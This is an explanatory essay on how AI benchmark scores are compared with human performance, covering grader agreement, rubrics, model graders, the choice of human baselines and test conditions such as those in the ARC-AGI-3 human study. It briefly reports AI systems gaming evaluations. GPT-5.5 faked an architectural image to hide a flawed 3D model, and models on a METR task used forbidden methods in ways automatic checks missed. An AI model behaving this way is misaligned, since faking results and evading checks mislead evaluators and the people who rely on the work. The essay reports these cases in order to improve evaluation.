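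On GDPval, two experts agreed 70.8% of the time, with half credit when one saw a tie and the other a winner. Patwardhan and colleagues did not report kappa because they considered it less directly applicable to ordered verdicts like these, although weighted versions of kappa do give partial credit. If graders preferred the model 45% of the time, preferred the professional 45% of the time and saw a tie in the other 10%, chance agreement with half credit would be 50.5%, and weighted kappa would be roughly 0.41.

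Low agreement between graders is a particular problem for claims of human-level performance because careless grading moves a model's win rate toward 50%, which can be mistaken for parity. Graders who tossed a coin would choose any model's work half the time, however bad it was. Milder disagreement has a smaller effect. Suppose each grader has an 82% chance of picking the work that most experts would prefer, so that two graders agree on about 70% of comparisons. A model that most experts would consider worse on 80% of the tasks then wins 31% of the comparisons instead of 20%, and one that they would consider better on 80% of the tasks wins only 69%.

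GDPval's graders were clearly not choosing at random, since GPT-4o had a win rate of only 12.5%. But they agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's, and less about the best models, which are the ones people might call human-level. Using more graders for each task would average out individual errors but not a bias they share. And if experts have different tastes, a win rate of 50% may mean that half the profession would prefer the model's work on a typical task, rather than that the model does better on half the tasks.

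### Rubrics

A rubric breaks the judgement into smaller ones. For the patient's letter, a pharmacist might give 10 points for warning the patient not to take the two drugs together, 5 for describing the symptoms to watch for and 3 for plain language. She might deduct 10 points for telling the patient to stop an essential medicine without seeing a doctor. A letter that gives the warning in plain language but includes the dangerous advice gets 10 + 3 − 10 = 3 points out of 18, or 17%.

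For Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, 182 professionals wrote 600 questions on finance and 500 on law, with a rubric for each question. A rubric has 10 to 30 criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. A model, o4 Mini, decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and a total below zero counts as zero. On the harder half of the questions, the best models scored 0.39 in finance and 0.37 in law.

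Scale AI had the criteria checked by independent experts, who agreed with 93.9% of them. This shows that the criteria were clear and sensible, but not that the rubrics were complete. If the pharmacist forgot to include a penalty for inventing a side effect, a grader who follows her rubric will not penalise a letter that invents one.

A score of 0.39 also does not mean 39% of a professional's ability. A good lawyer answering the same questions might miss many of the criteria too, because whoever wrote the rubric could spend far longer thinking about what an ideal answer should contain.

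The final score also depends on how the developer adds up the criteria. If a model has a 90% chance of meeting each of 16 criteria, independently of the others, it meets 90% of them on average but all 16 only 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶). The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria in the AA-Briefcase benchmark than any other model, but met all of them on only 3% of the tasks. Partial credit suits a draft that a colleague will revise, while a hospital that sends letters straight to patients needs to know how many are right in every respect.

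### Checking a model grader before it replaces people

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so developers often use a *model grader*, an AI model that scores the work instead. They check it by having people and the model grade the same sample, then comparing how often the model agrees with people to how often people agree with each other. Scale AI reports that o4 Mini agreed with experts on 80.2% of criteria, about the same as the 79.6% agreement between two experts.

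Patwardhan and colleagues trained a grader for GDPval that agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, about 5 percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other. Assuming the same split of verdicts as before, its weighted kappa would be about 0.31, a quarter lower than the 0.41 for two experts. The grader was less reliable on work from OpenAI's more capable models, which fits the tendency of models to favour their own output. It also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as its lack of internet access. OpenAI does not treat the grader as a full substitute for experts.

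Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this kind of check into a statistical test. The test takes each human grader in turn and compares how well that person and the model match the remaining graders. Across ten datasets and six models, they found that models could sometimes replace people, and that the wording of the instructions affected grading quality.

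The original test requires the same people to grade every item, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items, with several human grades for each, and replaces one of those grades with the model's. The model passes if the grades in the mixed panel agree with each other about as well as those in the all-human panel. About 100 items were often enough. Models passed in about half of the real cases, and the result depended mainly on the task. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that passed as a grader of legal advice will also pass on patient letters.

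Both tests use human graders as the standard, so the standard is low wherever people disagree a lot. A model grader can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still be biased. Suppose the two pharmacists disagree on 20 of the 100 letters, and each is more lenient on ten. The model grader also disagrees with one of the pharmacists on 20 letters, but always because it passes a letter that she failed. Agreement is 80% in both cases, but the model grader passes 90 letters and that pharmacist passes 70. The developer should therefore compare pass rates as well as agreement.

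The Decoder reports that a model grader on the Remote Labor Index ranked the new AI systems correctly but scored Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high and GPT-5.5 almost three times too high. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building while its actual 3D model was flawed. To notice this, a grader has to open the 3D file in the right software and inspect it, which current agents do badly. A developer could have used these grades to pick the best model, but they would have been badly misleading for comparing the models with people.

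In the more recent *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of grader matters by having three small models grade GLM 5.2's work on the 220 public GDPval tasks. Depending on the pair, two graders gave exactly the same verdict in 72.3% to 77.2% of comparisons. The main grader, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, a sample so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%.

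When GLM 5.2 did each task twice and Gemini graded both attempts, Gemini's decision was the same on 77.7% of the tasks, counting ties as wins. Two different graders judging the same work agreed on 72.8% to 79.2% of such decisions. Changing the grader therefore changed the decision about as often as having the model redo the task.

Some results are large enough to detect despite this much noise. Zeinali and colleagues also compared GLM 5.2 with experts who had used AI. The model matched or beat their work about half as often as it matched or beat the work of experts working alone. Different people produced the two sets of work, so AI assistance may not explain the whole difference.

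### When the grader is weaker than the model

Model graders can make serious mistakes even when there is a right answer. The same mathematical result can be written in many forms, so a grader has to decide whether a model's answer is equivalent to the one in the answer key. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, studied this on Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems with its own model grader, Omni-Judge. They cleaned up the problems, set aside 247 that didn't suit this kind of grading, and named the revised set Omni-MATH-2. Five models then answered the remaining 4,181 problems, and both Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini graded the answers.

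Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini graded GPT-5's answers and disagreed on 338 of them, or about 8%. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements and found that Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4%, excluding cases where the problem or its answer key was at fault. That rate applies only to the disagreements, since the two graders agreed on the other 92% of answers. Omni-Judge's usual mistake was failing to recognise a correct answer in a different form. In one case, GPT-5's answer and the key differed only in whether a fraction had been simplified.

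These errors affected some models much more than others. Omni-Judge scored Gemini 3 Pro lower than GPT-5 mini did, by 3.3 points on the easiest quarter of the problems and by 12 points on the hardest. With GPT-5 mini as the grader, Gemini moved into first place. Similar errors could distort a comparison with people. If human contestants tend to write their answers in the answer key's conventional form, a weak grader will accept more of their correct answers than of the model's.

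Checking whether model graders agreed would not have revealed every grading error. Some of the problems that Ballon and colleagues set aside refer to a diagram missing from the text. For 28 of these, GPT-5 correctly replied that it didn't have enough information. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies incorrect, and Omni-Judge marked 27 of them incorrect.

### When the spread of answers is the ground truth

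People can disagree without any of them being wrong. If researchers ask how much blame each of two careless drivers deserves for an accident, people's answers will differ, and no expert can correct them. A single label hides these differences. For example, Ying and colleagues asked people to rate how supportive the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 69.4, with a standard deviation of 21.6, but the benchmark's answer key labels the remark "unsupportive". Ying and colleagues recommend collecting many people's answers and comparing the model with the whole distribution. They also recommend asking participants how confident they are, because someone who answers 60 may be unsure or may be quite certain that the remark is mildly supportive.

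In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) converted 258 psychology experiments from 100 papers into a common format so that 50 models could answer the same questions as the original participants. Most of the questions concern everyday reasoning about people and objects, and many have no correct answer.

The researchers used two main measures to compare the model's answers with people's. R² is the squared correlation between the model's average answers and people's, and it reaches 1 if the averages, plotted against each other, fall on a straight line. Divergence measures the distance between the two distributions of answers, from 0 for identical distributions to 1. To calculate the human figures, the researchers repeatedly split the participants into two random groups and compared the groups.

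| Type of experiment | R², best model | R², people | Divergence, best model | Divergence, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

The human R² measures how well the average of one group predicts the average of another. Averaging removes individual quirks, so a single participant would presumably score well below 0.93. The best model could therefore still resemble the crowd as closely as an ordinary person does. Wu and colleagues also had 521 new participants repeat 15 of the experiments. The new averages matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which leaves the model clearly behind but by less than in the table.

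The two measures can give very different results. A model that assigns every driver 20 points more blame than people do has an R² of 1, because a constant difference doesn't affect a correlation. And if half of the participants answer 0 and half answer 100, a model that always answers 50 matches the average exactly, although nobody gave that answer. Divergence catches both problems. But the models hardly varied their answers when asked the same question repeatedly, so Wu and colleagues had them state a distribution instead. The divergence scores therefore measure how well a model can describe people's disagreement, which is different from answering as a varied group of people would.

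A model may still perform at a human level on questions that have right answers. On the 11 experiments with published accuracy figures, people averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Matching the spread of pharmacists' answers is also the wrong standard for much of the drug test. If a third of pharmacists wrongly believe that two drugs are safe together, a model that gives the same wrong answer a third of the time meets that standard but endangers patients. The standard better suits questions such as whether a small risk of bleeding is worth accepting for better pain relief, because well-informed pharmacists may weigh the two differently. Even then, the developer should find out why they disagree. They may have different views about risk, or the question may have left out the patient's age and led them to imagine different patients.

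## Choosing the people who stand for "human"

Once the developer has sound questions and a way to mark the answers, people have to take the test. The human score can depend a lot on who those people are, as shown by GLUE, a set of nine tests of English from 2018. Test-takers judge whether a sentence is grammatical in one test and whether two questions mean the same thing in another. Language models improved so quickly on GLUE that Nangia and Bowman measured how well people did on it in *Human vs. Muppet* (2019).

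"Human vs. Muppet" measured human performance on the GLUE benchmark using crowdworkers, who do small online jobs for pay. For each test, workers read short instructions and practised on 20 examples. The bar for continuing was deliberately low: workers needed 65% correct, and could change their practice answers after seeing the right ones. Five workers then answered each of up to 500 questions per test, and their majority answer was used as the human answer. Humans scored 87.1 overall, compared with 80.5 for Google's BERT and 83.9 for the best model at the time.

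By July 2019 a newer model had reached 88.4. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) carefully described this as surpassing "non-expert humans". Experts would probably have scored higher. On the grammar test, linguistics PhD students in an earlier study had scored 71.3, compared with 66.4 for the crowdworkers and 65.4 for the best model in Nangia and Bowman's comparison.

The models also had far more practice than the workers. On the question-matching test, BERT learned from 364,000 examples and did much better than the workers, who learned from 20. Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write instructions that fitted the answer key, so the workers may have understood the questions well but not what counted as "the same" in the key. When they trained BERT on at most 500 examples per test, its overall score fell to 68.5. A company that wants to find duplicate questions can ignore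 the workers' handicap, because it will use the fully trained model, but the handicap matters a great deal for a claim that BERT learns a language task as well as a person does.

### Why "superhuman" scores were disputed

Wang and colleagues replaced GLUE with SuperGLUE, a set of eight harder tests that most college-educated English speakers should be able to do. People averaged 89.8, and the best model in their paper averaged 71.5. Within a few years, seven systems ranked above the human baseline. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined where that baseline came from.

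People and systems had mostly not answered the same questions. On BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions about short passages, systems answered the full set, while people answered 100 questions, about 3% of the set. The people scored 89.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 83% to 95%. The best system's score of 92.4% falls inside that interval.

Pay varied too. Crowdworkers on one reading test averaged $3.60 an hour, while those on several other tests earned $23.75. On MultiRC, another reading test, nobody had recorded the pay, and the four people who took it scored about 8 points below the best system. Declerck and colleagues suspect that poor pay lowered some of the human scores. Flawed answer keys also lowered them. On a MultiRC question about what affects an object's motion, "Mass of the object" is marked correct but "The object's mass" is marked wrong. A careful reader will lose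 the point, though a system trained on similar questions may learn such quirks.

Declerck and colleagues found no real evidence that the systems were superhuman, but they also had no evidence that people were still better. They contrasted these baselines with chess, where IBM's Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov. Beating people who had practised on 20 positions would have shown much less.

### Mean, median, best person or committee

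Even after choosing the right people, the developer has to decide which figure to compare with the model's score. Suppose seven pharmacists score 95%, 92%, 90%, 88%, 86%, 60% and 42% on the drug test, and the model scores 83%.

| Human figure | Score | The model's position |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 79% | 4 points above |
| Median | 88% | 5 points below |
| Best person | 95% | 12 points below |

The developer could truthfully say that the model beats the pharmacists' average, although five of the seven did better than the model. The two lowest scorers pull the average down, perhaps because they know little about drug interactions or because they rushed. The developer should set the rules for excluding people before seeing any scores. Otherwise, it could easily exclude whoever spoils the result it prefers.

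A committee's majority vote can be much more accurate than its members' individual answers. If five people each have an 80% chance of answering a yes/no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 94% of the time. A model that scores 90% is then better than every member but worse than the committee. Real committees gain less because people tend to make the same mistakes. Most of SuperGLUE's human scores came from majority votes, but the score on one test of word meanings was an average of individual scores, so the overall human score of 89.8 mixes the two methods. A hospital where a panel decides every case could reasonably compare a model with a panel, but if pharmacists normally work alone, individual scores are the better comparison.

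The best score in a group depends on luck and on the size of the group. Suppose 30 pharmacists would each answer 85% of all possible drug questions correctly. On a test of 100 questions, the highest score among them will be about 92% on average, just by chance. Or suppose one pharmacist in 100 is exceptional. A group of 10 has about a 10% chance of including one, and a group of 300 has a 95% chance. A developer who tests fewer people will therefore find it easier to claim that a model beats "the best human". Choosing a recognised champion in advance or retesting the top scorer on new questions avoids this problem.

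Declerck and colleagues recommend publishing every participant's individual answers. Readers could then work out the median, the best score or the result of a vote themselves instead of relying on the developer's choice.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

The framework that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 replaces the single score with a profile of ten mental faculties. Eight of these are basic:

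- perception
- generation, which covers producing text, speech and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten would fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

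In their protocol, evaluators first give the system many tasks for each faculty, ideally private ones that an independent party has checked. They then give people the same tasks and use both sets of results to build a profile of the system's percentile among people for each faculty. A system might outperform 95% of people on memory but only 20% on social cognition, and an average over the ten faculties could hide that weakness.

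Burnell and colleagues chose adults with at least an upper secondary education. They wanted a wide sample because people's abilities vary so much, and they wanted to know how systems would cope with real situations, which call for knowledge and skills that people usually develop fully only as adults, often through schooling. The definition is also more stable than recruiting whoever is available, so two laboratories could compare their results. But a sample from one country would fit the definition as well as a sample from the whole world, and the two might produce quite different percentiles.

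A system just above the median on each of the ten faculties outscores at least half of the sample on any one of them, but it outscores fewer than half on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, that share would be only about one person in 1,024 (0.5¹⁰). The real share would be higher, because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. Someone with a poor memory and excellent social judgement may be better than such a system at a job that depends on social judgement.

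A sample that suits tests of general faculties still represents a profession poorly. Burnell and colleagues want further scrutiny of any system that reaches the 99th percentile on everything, since no practical sample covers the full range of human ability. They also consider it essential to test a system on the actual job before deploying it. A hospital would therefore still need to test pharmacists as the comparison group for a system meant to do pharmacy work.

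So far the framework is mainly a plan, and the profiles in the paper belong to hypothetical systems. Google launched it with a $200,000 competition to design tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps in existing tests, including attention and learning, and promised results by 1 June 2026. Google DeepMind does not appear to have published scores from a representative human sample since then, though it may have collected some. In November, Kelly (2026) announced in *Humanity's First Exam* another test and competition from Google, this time on the reliability of language models, with 544 prompts. Measuring reliability is useful, but it is a different task from ranking a system among people on ten faculties.

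Industry leaders have made public claims without waiting for such measurements. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI (artificial general intelligence) had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Nobody can check whether they were right without knowing which people and tasks they had in mind.

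### Calibrating questions against the whole world

A more ambitious proposal is to use everyone alive as the reference population. Nobody can give every benchmark to a random sample of humanity, so *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) tries to estimate how such a sample would do.

Large groups of people had already answered the first questions, which came from PISA, a test of 15-year-olds in many countries, and TIMSS, a test of mathematics and science in schools. The rest came from a short reasoning test in the UK Biobank health study, an open collection of puzzles called ICAR, and a benchmark of language-model reliability, which supplied 401 questions. Questions that needed pictures were left out. A language model then rated each remaining question on 18 scales, such as how much knowledge or attention it demands.

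The next step was to estimate the share of the world's population that could answer each question. The researchers gave language models the question, its answer, a description of the people who had taken the test and their success rate. They asked for the success rate in the target population, taking account of differences in age, schooling, language and health. If p is that estimated rate, the question's level is

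L = −log_B(p).

The base B sets the size of the step between levels. With B = 10, a question that 10% of people can answer is at level 1, one that 1% can answer is at level 2, and one that 0.1% can answer is at level 3. This spreads out the rare abilities that a percentile scale squeezes together between 99 and 100. It would also let evaluators compare benchmarks even if no group of people has taken all of them. But rare abilities are very hard to measure directly. At level 5, only one person in 100,000 succeeds, so a study would have to test about a million people to find ten who do.

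The estimates are therefore only as good as the language models' guesses about people. Romero and colleagues checked these guesses by giving the models the success rates of one subgroup, such as women or younger people, and asking for the rates of everyone who took the test. On the ICAR puzzles, the models were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with nearly 7 points when assuming that everyone does as well as the subgroup.

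On TIMSS they did not. Their errors averaged 12 to 16 points, and their predictions correlated with the true rates at about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted rates correlated with the true rates at about 0.83. Romero and colleagues attribute the poor result to the variety of subjects and countries in TIMSS and expect better models to improve on it, but a worldwide estimate has to cover even more variety.

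The check was also much easier than the real task. Each subgroup was part of the full group whose results the models had to predict, whereas a worldwide estimate might have to extrapolate from schoolchildren to 70-year-olds who left school at 12. No worldwide results exist to check that estimate against. Researchers could predict results for groups outside the data, such as older adults in several countries, and then test those people. Until someone does this, a model's "position among humanity" partly reflects other language models' estimates of human performance.

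The choice of base also makes a large difference. When the researchers compared their estimates with the original difficulty ratings, a base of 10 was wrong for many of the scales. For knowledge, they estimated a base of about 5.1, which puts level 3 at roughly one person in 130 instead of one in 1,000. For volume, which reflects how much material a task involves, the base was about 32, which puts level 3 at roughly one person in 33,000. For comprehension, it was close to 1, so questions with higher ratings were hardly more difficult for people, at least by the language models' estimates.

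### Human tiers on Epoch's scale

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a policy research group, tried to place several human groups on one scale using scores other researchers had published. It used the "Rosetta Stone" method, developed by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which estimates model ability and benchmark difficulty together and can compare models that never took the same test. The Epoch Capabilities Index is based on the same method but uses different numbers. The lab entered each human group as if it were another model.

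| Group | Estimated capability | Published scores used |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | 3 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | 4 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 3 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | 2 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | 2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored 2.54, level with the domain experts. GPT-5, the strongest model in the database, scored 2.81. The lab concludes that the best models passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in 2025. It extends the trend to forecast that they will match top performers around October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

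That interval looks too narrow given how little is known about the top performers. Their tier depends on two scores of 90%, one from a mathematics olympiad champion on a set of competition problems and the other from a top player on GeoBench, which tests how well people can work out where photographs were taken. The champion's score covers problems of every difficulty, but the lab used it as a score on the hardest ones.

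The committee tier has a more serious problem. One of its two scores, 79.6%, measures how often expert graders agreed with each other on Scale AI's benchmark, not how well a committee answered the questions. The other is 35% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and it counts every problem that at least one of several teams solved. This is closer to giving a model several attempts than to asking a committee for one answer.

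Some of the other scores are not much more reliable. The expert score of 89.8% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, is an estimate by the benchmark's designers. On GPQA Diamond, two groups that both count as "domain experts" scored 81.2% and 69.7%.

The order of the tiers also depends on which benchmarks the lab included. With all 38, average people ranked above experts. The method gave average people a lot of credit because they had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for people but were long hard for AI. Experts had mostly taken difficult science tests. The lab therefore left out 8 benchmarks and kept mainly technical and scientific ones. This is defensible for a claim about technical questions, but it means the scale can't rank people's abilities in general.

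When the lab posted its results on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that average people, generalists and experts are all still employable. The lab replied that its tiers describe accuracy on closed-ended benchmark questions and do not show that models can replace anyone. If the tiers are read that way, their broad order is plausible, but the exact distances between them deserve little weight.

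### How long is an eight-hour task?

People with similar skills can differ greatly in how well they know a given project. METR rates software tasks by how long they take skilled people who have no special knowledge of the project. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) compared such people with the maintainers of one of METR's own software projects, who knew its code well. Both groups worked on real issues from the project, and times were recorded for both groups on four of them.

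| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 76 minutes |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 5.7 | 93 minutes |
| 9-2 | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | 64 minutes |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 19 | 88 minutes |

Kwa and colleagues report that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Contractors often had to learn about tools and methods that the maintainers used every day. On issue 8, the contractor's solution also needed changes before anyone could use it, so the real gap was larger. On issue 9-2, the contractor worked on a slightly different version.

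If the same ratios held for longer work, a task that takes a contractor eight hours would take a maintainer, the person who normally does it, between 27 and 96 minutes. A report that an AI agent can do "an eight-hour task" would then overstate how long the work normally takes.

The last column shows that the contractors needed about 80 extra minutes on average, whether the maintainer had taken 5 minutes or 20. If getting to know the project adds a fixed 80 minutes rather than multiplying the time, a maintainer would need about 6 hours and 40 minutes for the contractor's eight-hour task, and the two descriptions would nearly agree. Four short issues aren't enough to show which pattern holds for long tasks. The ratio probably shrinks as tasks get longer, but an outsider may also have to keep learning new things about a large project.

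Annotators for SWE-bench Verified estimated how long each repair would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. METR had contractors try four of the repairs estimated at less than 15 minutes, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Some of the estimates may have been too low, but the contractors' unfamiliarity with the code probably explains part of the difference.

Skill can shift the figure in the opposite direction. Kwa and colleagues believe their contractors are much more skilled than the average software engineer, who might need more than eight hours for an "eight-hour" task even with the same knowledge of the project.

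The AI agents' results on METR's own issues fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Issue 11 only required comments in ten files, which took a maintainer five minutes, but none of the agents managed it properly in about 30 attempts. The agents usually knew the tools that had puzzled the contractors but struggled with the wider context of the project. Contractor times may therefore be a reasonable guide to what an agent can do when it is new to a project, but a manager would need a maintainer's times to judge whether the agent would save that maintainer any work.

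## Testing people under comparable conditions

Once a group of pharmacists has agreed to take the drug test, the developer must decide what to tell them, which reference books to allow, how long to give them and how much to pay them. These decisions affect the human score, and some have no exact counterpart for the model, which doesn't need breaks but can run out of tokens.

### Performance and competence

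Psychologists often compare minds that can't take a test in the same way, such as those of babies and adults. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) applies to AI their distinction between *competence*, the knowledge or ability a system has, and *performance*, what it does when tested.

In puppet shows, babies stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, as if the floating surprises them. So they probably drop their toys because they can't yet control their hands well, rather than because they don't understand gravity.

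Sometimes the difference remains after researchers remove the obstacle. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers don't learn to speak, but that may only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar, which is better evidence that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

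In the drug test, a pharmacist who runs out of time on a question she could have answered has a performance problem, as does a model whose reply hits the length limit before it gets to the answer. Firestone suggests three ways to make such comparisons fairer: giving the machine human-like limits, giving people machine-like limits, or giving each a version of the task that suits it.

Earlier research had reported a difference between people and neural networks in recognising objects. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) found that this difference disappeared when they made the conditions more equal.

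They also found that a network had learned less than its high score suggested. They trained it to tell whether a line in a picture closed into a loop, and it was right 99.95% of the time, compared with 88% for people. But when they changed the colour of the lines, the network did little better than guessing. People still scored about 90% when the lines were white instead of black.

One could use Firestone's distinction to blame any failure on the test conditions. Nim's case suggests that evaluators can guard against this by naming the obstacle, removing it and testing again. A hospital may not care why a model fails, though, because a model that can identify an interaction but doesn't mention it is still dangerous.

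### How each condition can shift the result

Pharmacists who volunteer for a test of drug knowledge are probably better at it than those who decline, so their scores overstate the profession's ability and make the model look worse than it should. Paying participants properly helps, because it also attracts people who don't enjoy tests.

*Instructions.* Burnell and colleagues' rule of equal instructions also covers worked examples. But the model has an advantage if a developer rewrote its prompt twenty times to get better answers while the pharmacists see the first draft. Trying the instructions on a few pharmacists who won't take the real test would reveal confusing wording.

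People who have never seen the question format will make mistakes that have nothing to do with drugs, which lowers the human score. A few practice questions prevent most of these mistakes. People also get tired during long tests, whereas *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that an algorithm can run through many trials without its performance getting worse. At two minutes a question, a 300-item drug test takes a pharmacist ten hours. The developer should spread it over several sessions and vary the question order, so that tiredness doesn't always affect the same questions.

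Pharmacists look things up at work, so a closed-book test understates what they can do there. If the model can search the web and they can't, the comparison favours the model even more. The developer could test the pharmacists and the model with and without references and report all four scores.

A short time limit turns a test of knowledge into a test of speed, which a model will usually win. The developer could record each pharmacist's answer after two minutes and again after ten. If the pharmacists' score rises from 70% to 88%, a model that scores 80% does better than they do in two minutes but worse than they do in ten.

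Paying participants a flat fee gives them little reason to persist with a hard question. A bonus for each correct answer encourages effort, but if participants can choose their questions, it also encourages them to skip the hard ones. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developers should report how long participants had and how they were paid, including any bonuses.

Someone who secretly looks up answers raises the human score. A supervised test centre prevents most of this cheating, and screen recordings let the developer detect it afterwards. Recordings can also show whether a person lacked the knowledge or misread the screen. The developer should check the model's logs to the same standard, since models break rules too. One of METR's research tasks prohibits certain programming methods, but models sometimes used them indirectly, in ways that automatic checks could not detect.

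Evaluators can rarely test people and models under perfectly equal conditions. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), guidance on reporting AI tests, therefore covers how evaluators made the conditions comparable and what limitations remain.

### The ARC-AGI-3 study

The ARC Prize Foundation took unusual care over these conditions when it tested people on ARC-AGI-3, its set of games without instructions. Members of the public came to a test centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. They received about $130, plus $5 for each game they solved by completing all its levels. Each person could attempt a game only once, was prompted to finish after 20 minutes, and had to stop after 30.

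People and models got the same short prompt and the same list of actions, and neither was told that this was an ARC test. The foundation allowed no practice because the games measure how well a player learns something unfamiliar. The sessions were supervised, so human participants also had little opportunity to consult a chatbot.

ARC Prize has published two figures for the number of participants. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives 458, while *ARC-AGI-3* gives 486 unique participants, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. The figure of 486 is better for the whole study because the paper states what it covers. ARC Prize may have excluded the other 28 people's sessions from its analysis, but neither account explains the gap. The gap makes little difference to the results, since most games had only about ten players each.

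The excluded sessions came from a small group who rushed through the games and often abandoned harder ones to try more easy ones. The foundation thinks they misunderstood the bonus. Excluding these sessions is reasonable if the aim is to find out what people can do when they try, but it probably raises the human success rate.

The bonus may also have led other players to give up early. A successful attempt took a median of 8.1 minutes, so someone stuck on a hard game could often earn more by starting another. Unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, well short of the limit. Some of those players might have solved the game if they had kept going, in which case their failure would reflect performance rather than competence.

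ARC Prize did not choose participants to match the population. It calls the study "controlled" but describes the panel for each game as small and "uncontrolled". Both can be right, since it controlled the conditions but not the mix of people. Adults free for a session in San Francisco on a Monday, Wednesday or Friday may differ from adults elsewhere.

### What "100% solvable by humans" means

The foundation describes ARC-AGI-3 as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people solved each game. They could be a different two each time, so the figure doesn't show that a typical person can solve all the games, or even most of them.

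ARC Prize's table for the 25 public games lists 342 plays and 145 full solves, a success rate of about 42%. All 10 players solved the easiest game, but only 2 of 14 solved the hardest. In 15 of the 25 games, most players failed. The foundation officially scores models on private games that are deliberately harder, so the human success rate there is probably lower.

Counting only full solves is a strict measure, and many players came close. In the hardest public game, four of the players who failed completed eight of the nine levels. A model that fully solved 60% of the public games would still have a higher success rate than the people tested, but a reader who took "100% solvable" to describe ordinary players would think the model was far behind.

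The rule for accepting games also allows some that few people can solve. Suppose 20% of people can solve a game and ten people try it. The chance that nobody solves it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and the chance that exactly one person does is 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹, or about 27%. At least two people therefore solve the game about 62% of the time, which is enough for it to pass.

| Share of people who can solve the game | Chance that at least two of ten solve it |
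|---|---|
| 5% | 9% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 62% |
| 50% | 99% |

Extra players make the rule easier to satisfy. *ARC-AGI-3* describes exactly ten people per game, but most of the public games had between 11 and 15 players, and one had 54. With 14 players, a game that 20% of people can solve has an 80% chance of passing.

The foundation also kept only 135 of its candidate games, and developers could revise a game that failed and test it again. These rules guaranteed the 100% solvability figure, because a game had to be solvable to enter the benchmark. The requirement is still useful because it shows that no game is impossible or broken. To describe a typical person, the foundation would need to report what share of the games each participant solved.

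### The same information in a different form

People saw the games as coloured pictures, whereas the official test gave models each picture as a grid of numbers. The grids contained the same information, but people would find them very hard to use. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this and other conditions affected GPT-5.6 Sol's performance on the public games. Each row of the table adds to the conditions in the row above. The score, out of 100, compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need.

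| Conditions for the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Official test, with grids of numbers | 13.33 |
| Pictures instead of grids | 47.32 |
| More actions and more time | 51.66 |
| One continuous conversation | 65.82 |
| Notes the model can write and reread, with advice on using them | 70.05 |
| Every past picture, available for inspection | 94.10 |
| Exact colour values | 99.00 |

With pictures alone, the score more than tripled, so much of the original gap came from performance constraints. A continuous conversation also seems fair, because people remember what they did a few minutes ago. But people could not call up a perfect record of every earlier screen, and nobody advised them on how to take notes. The conditions that produced the score of 65.82 are probably the closest to those people had.

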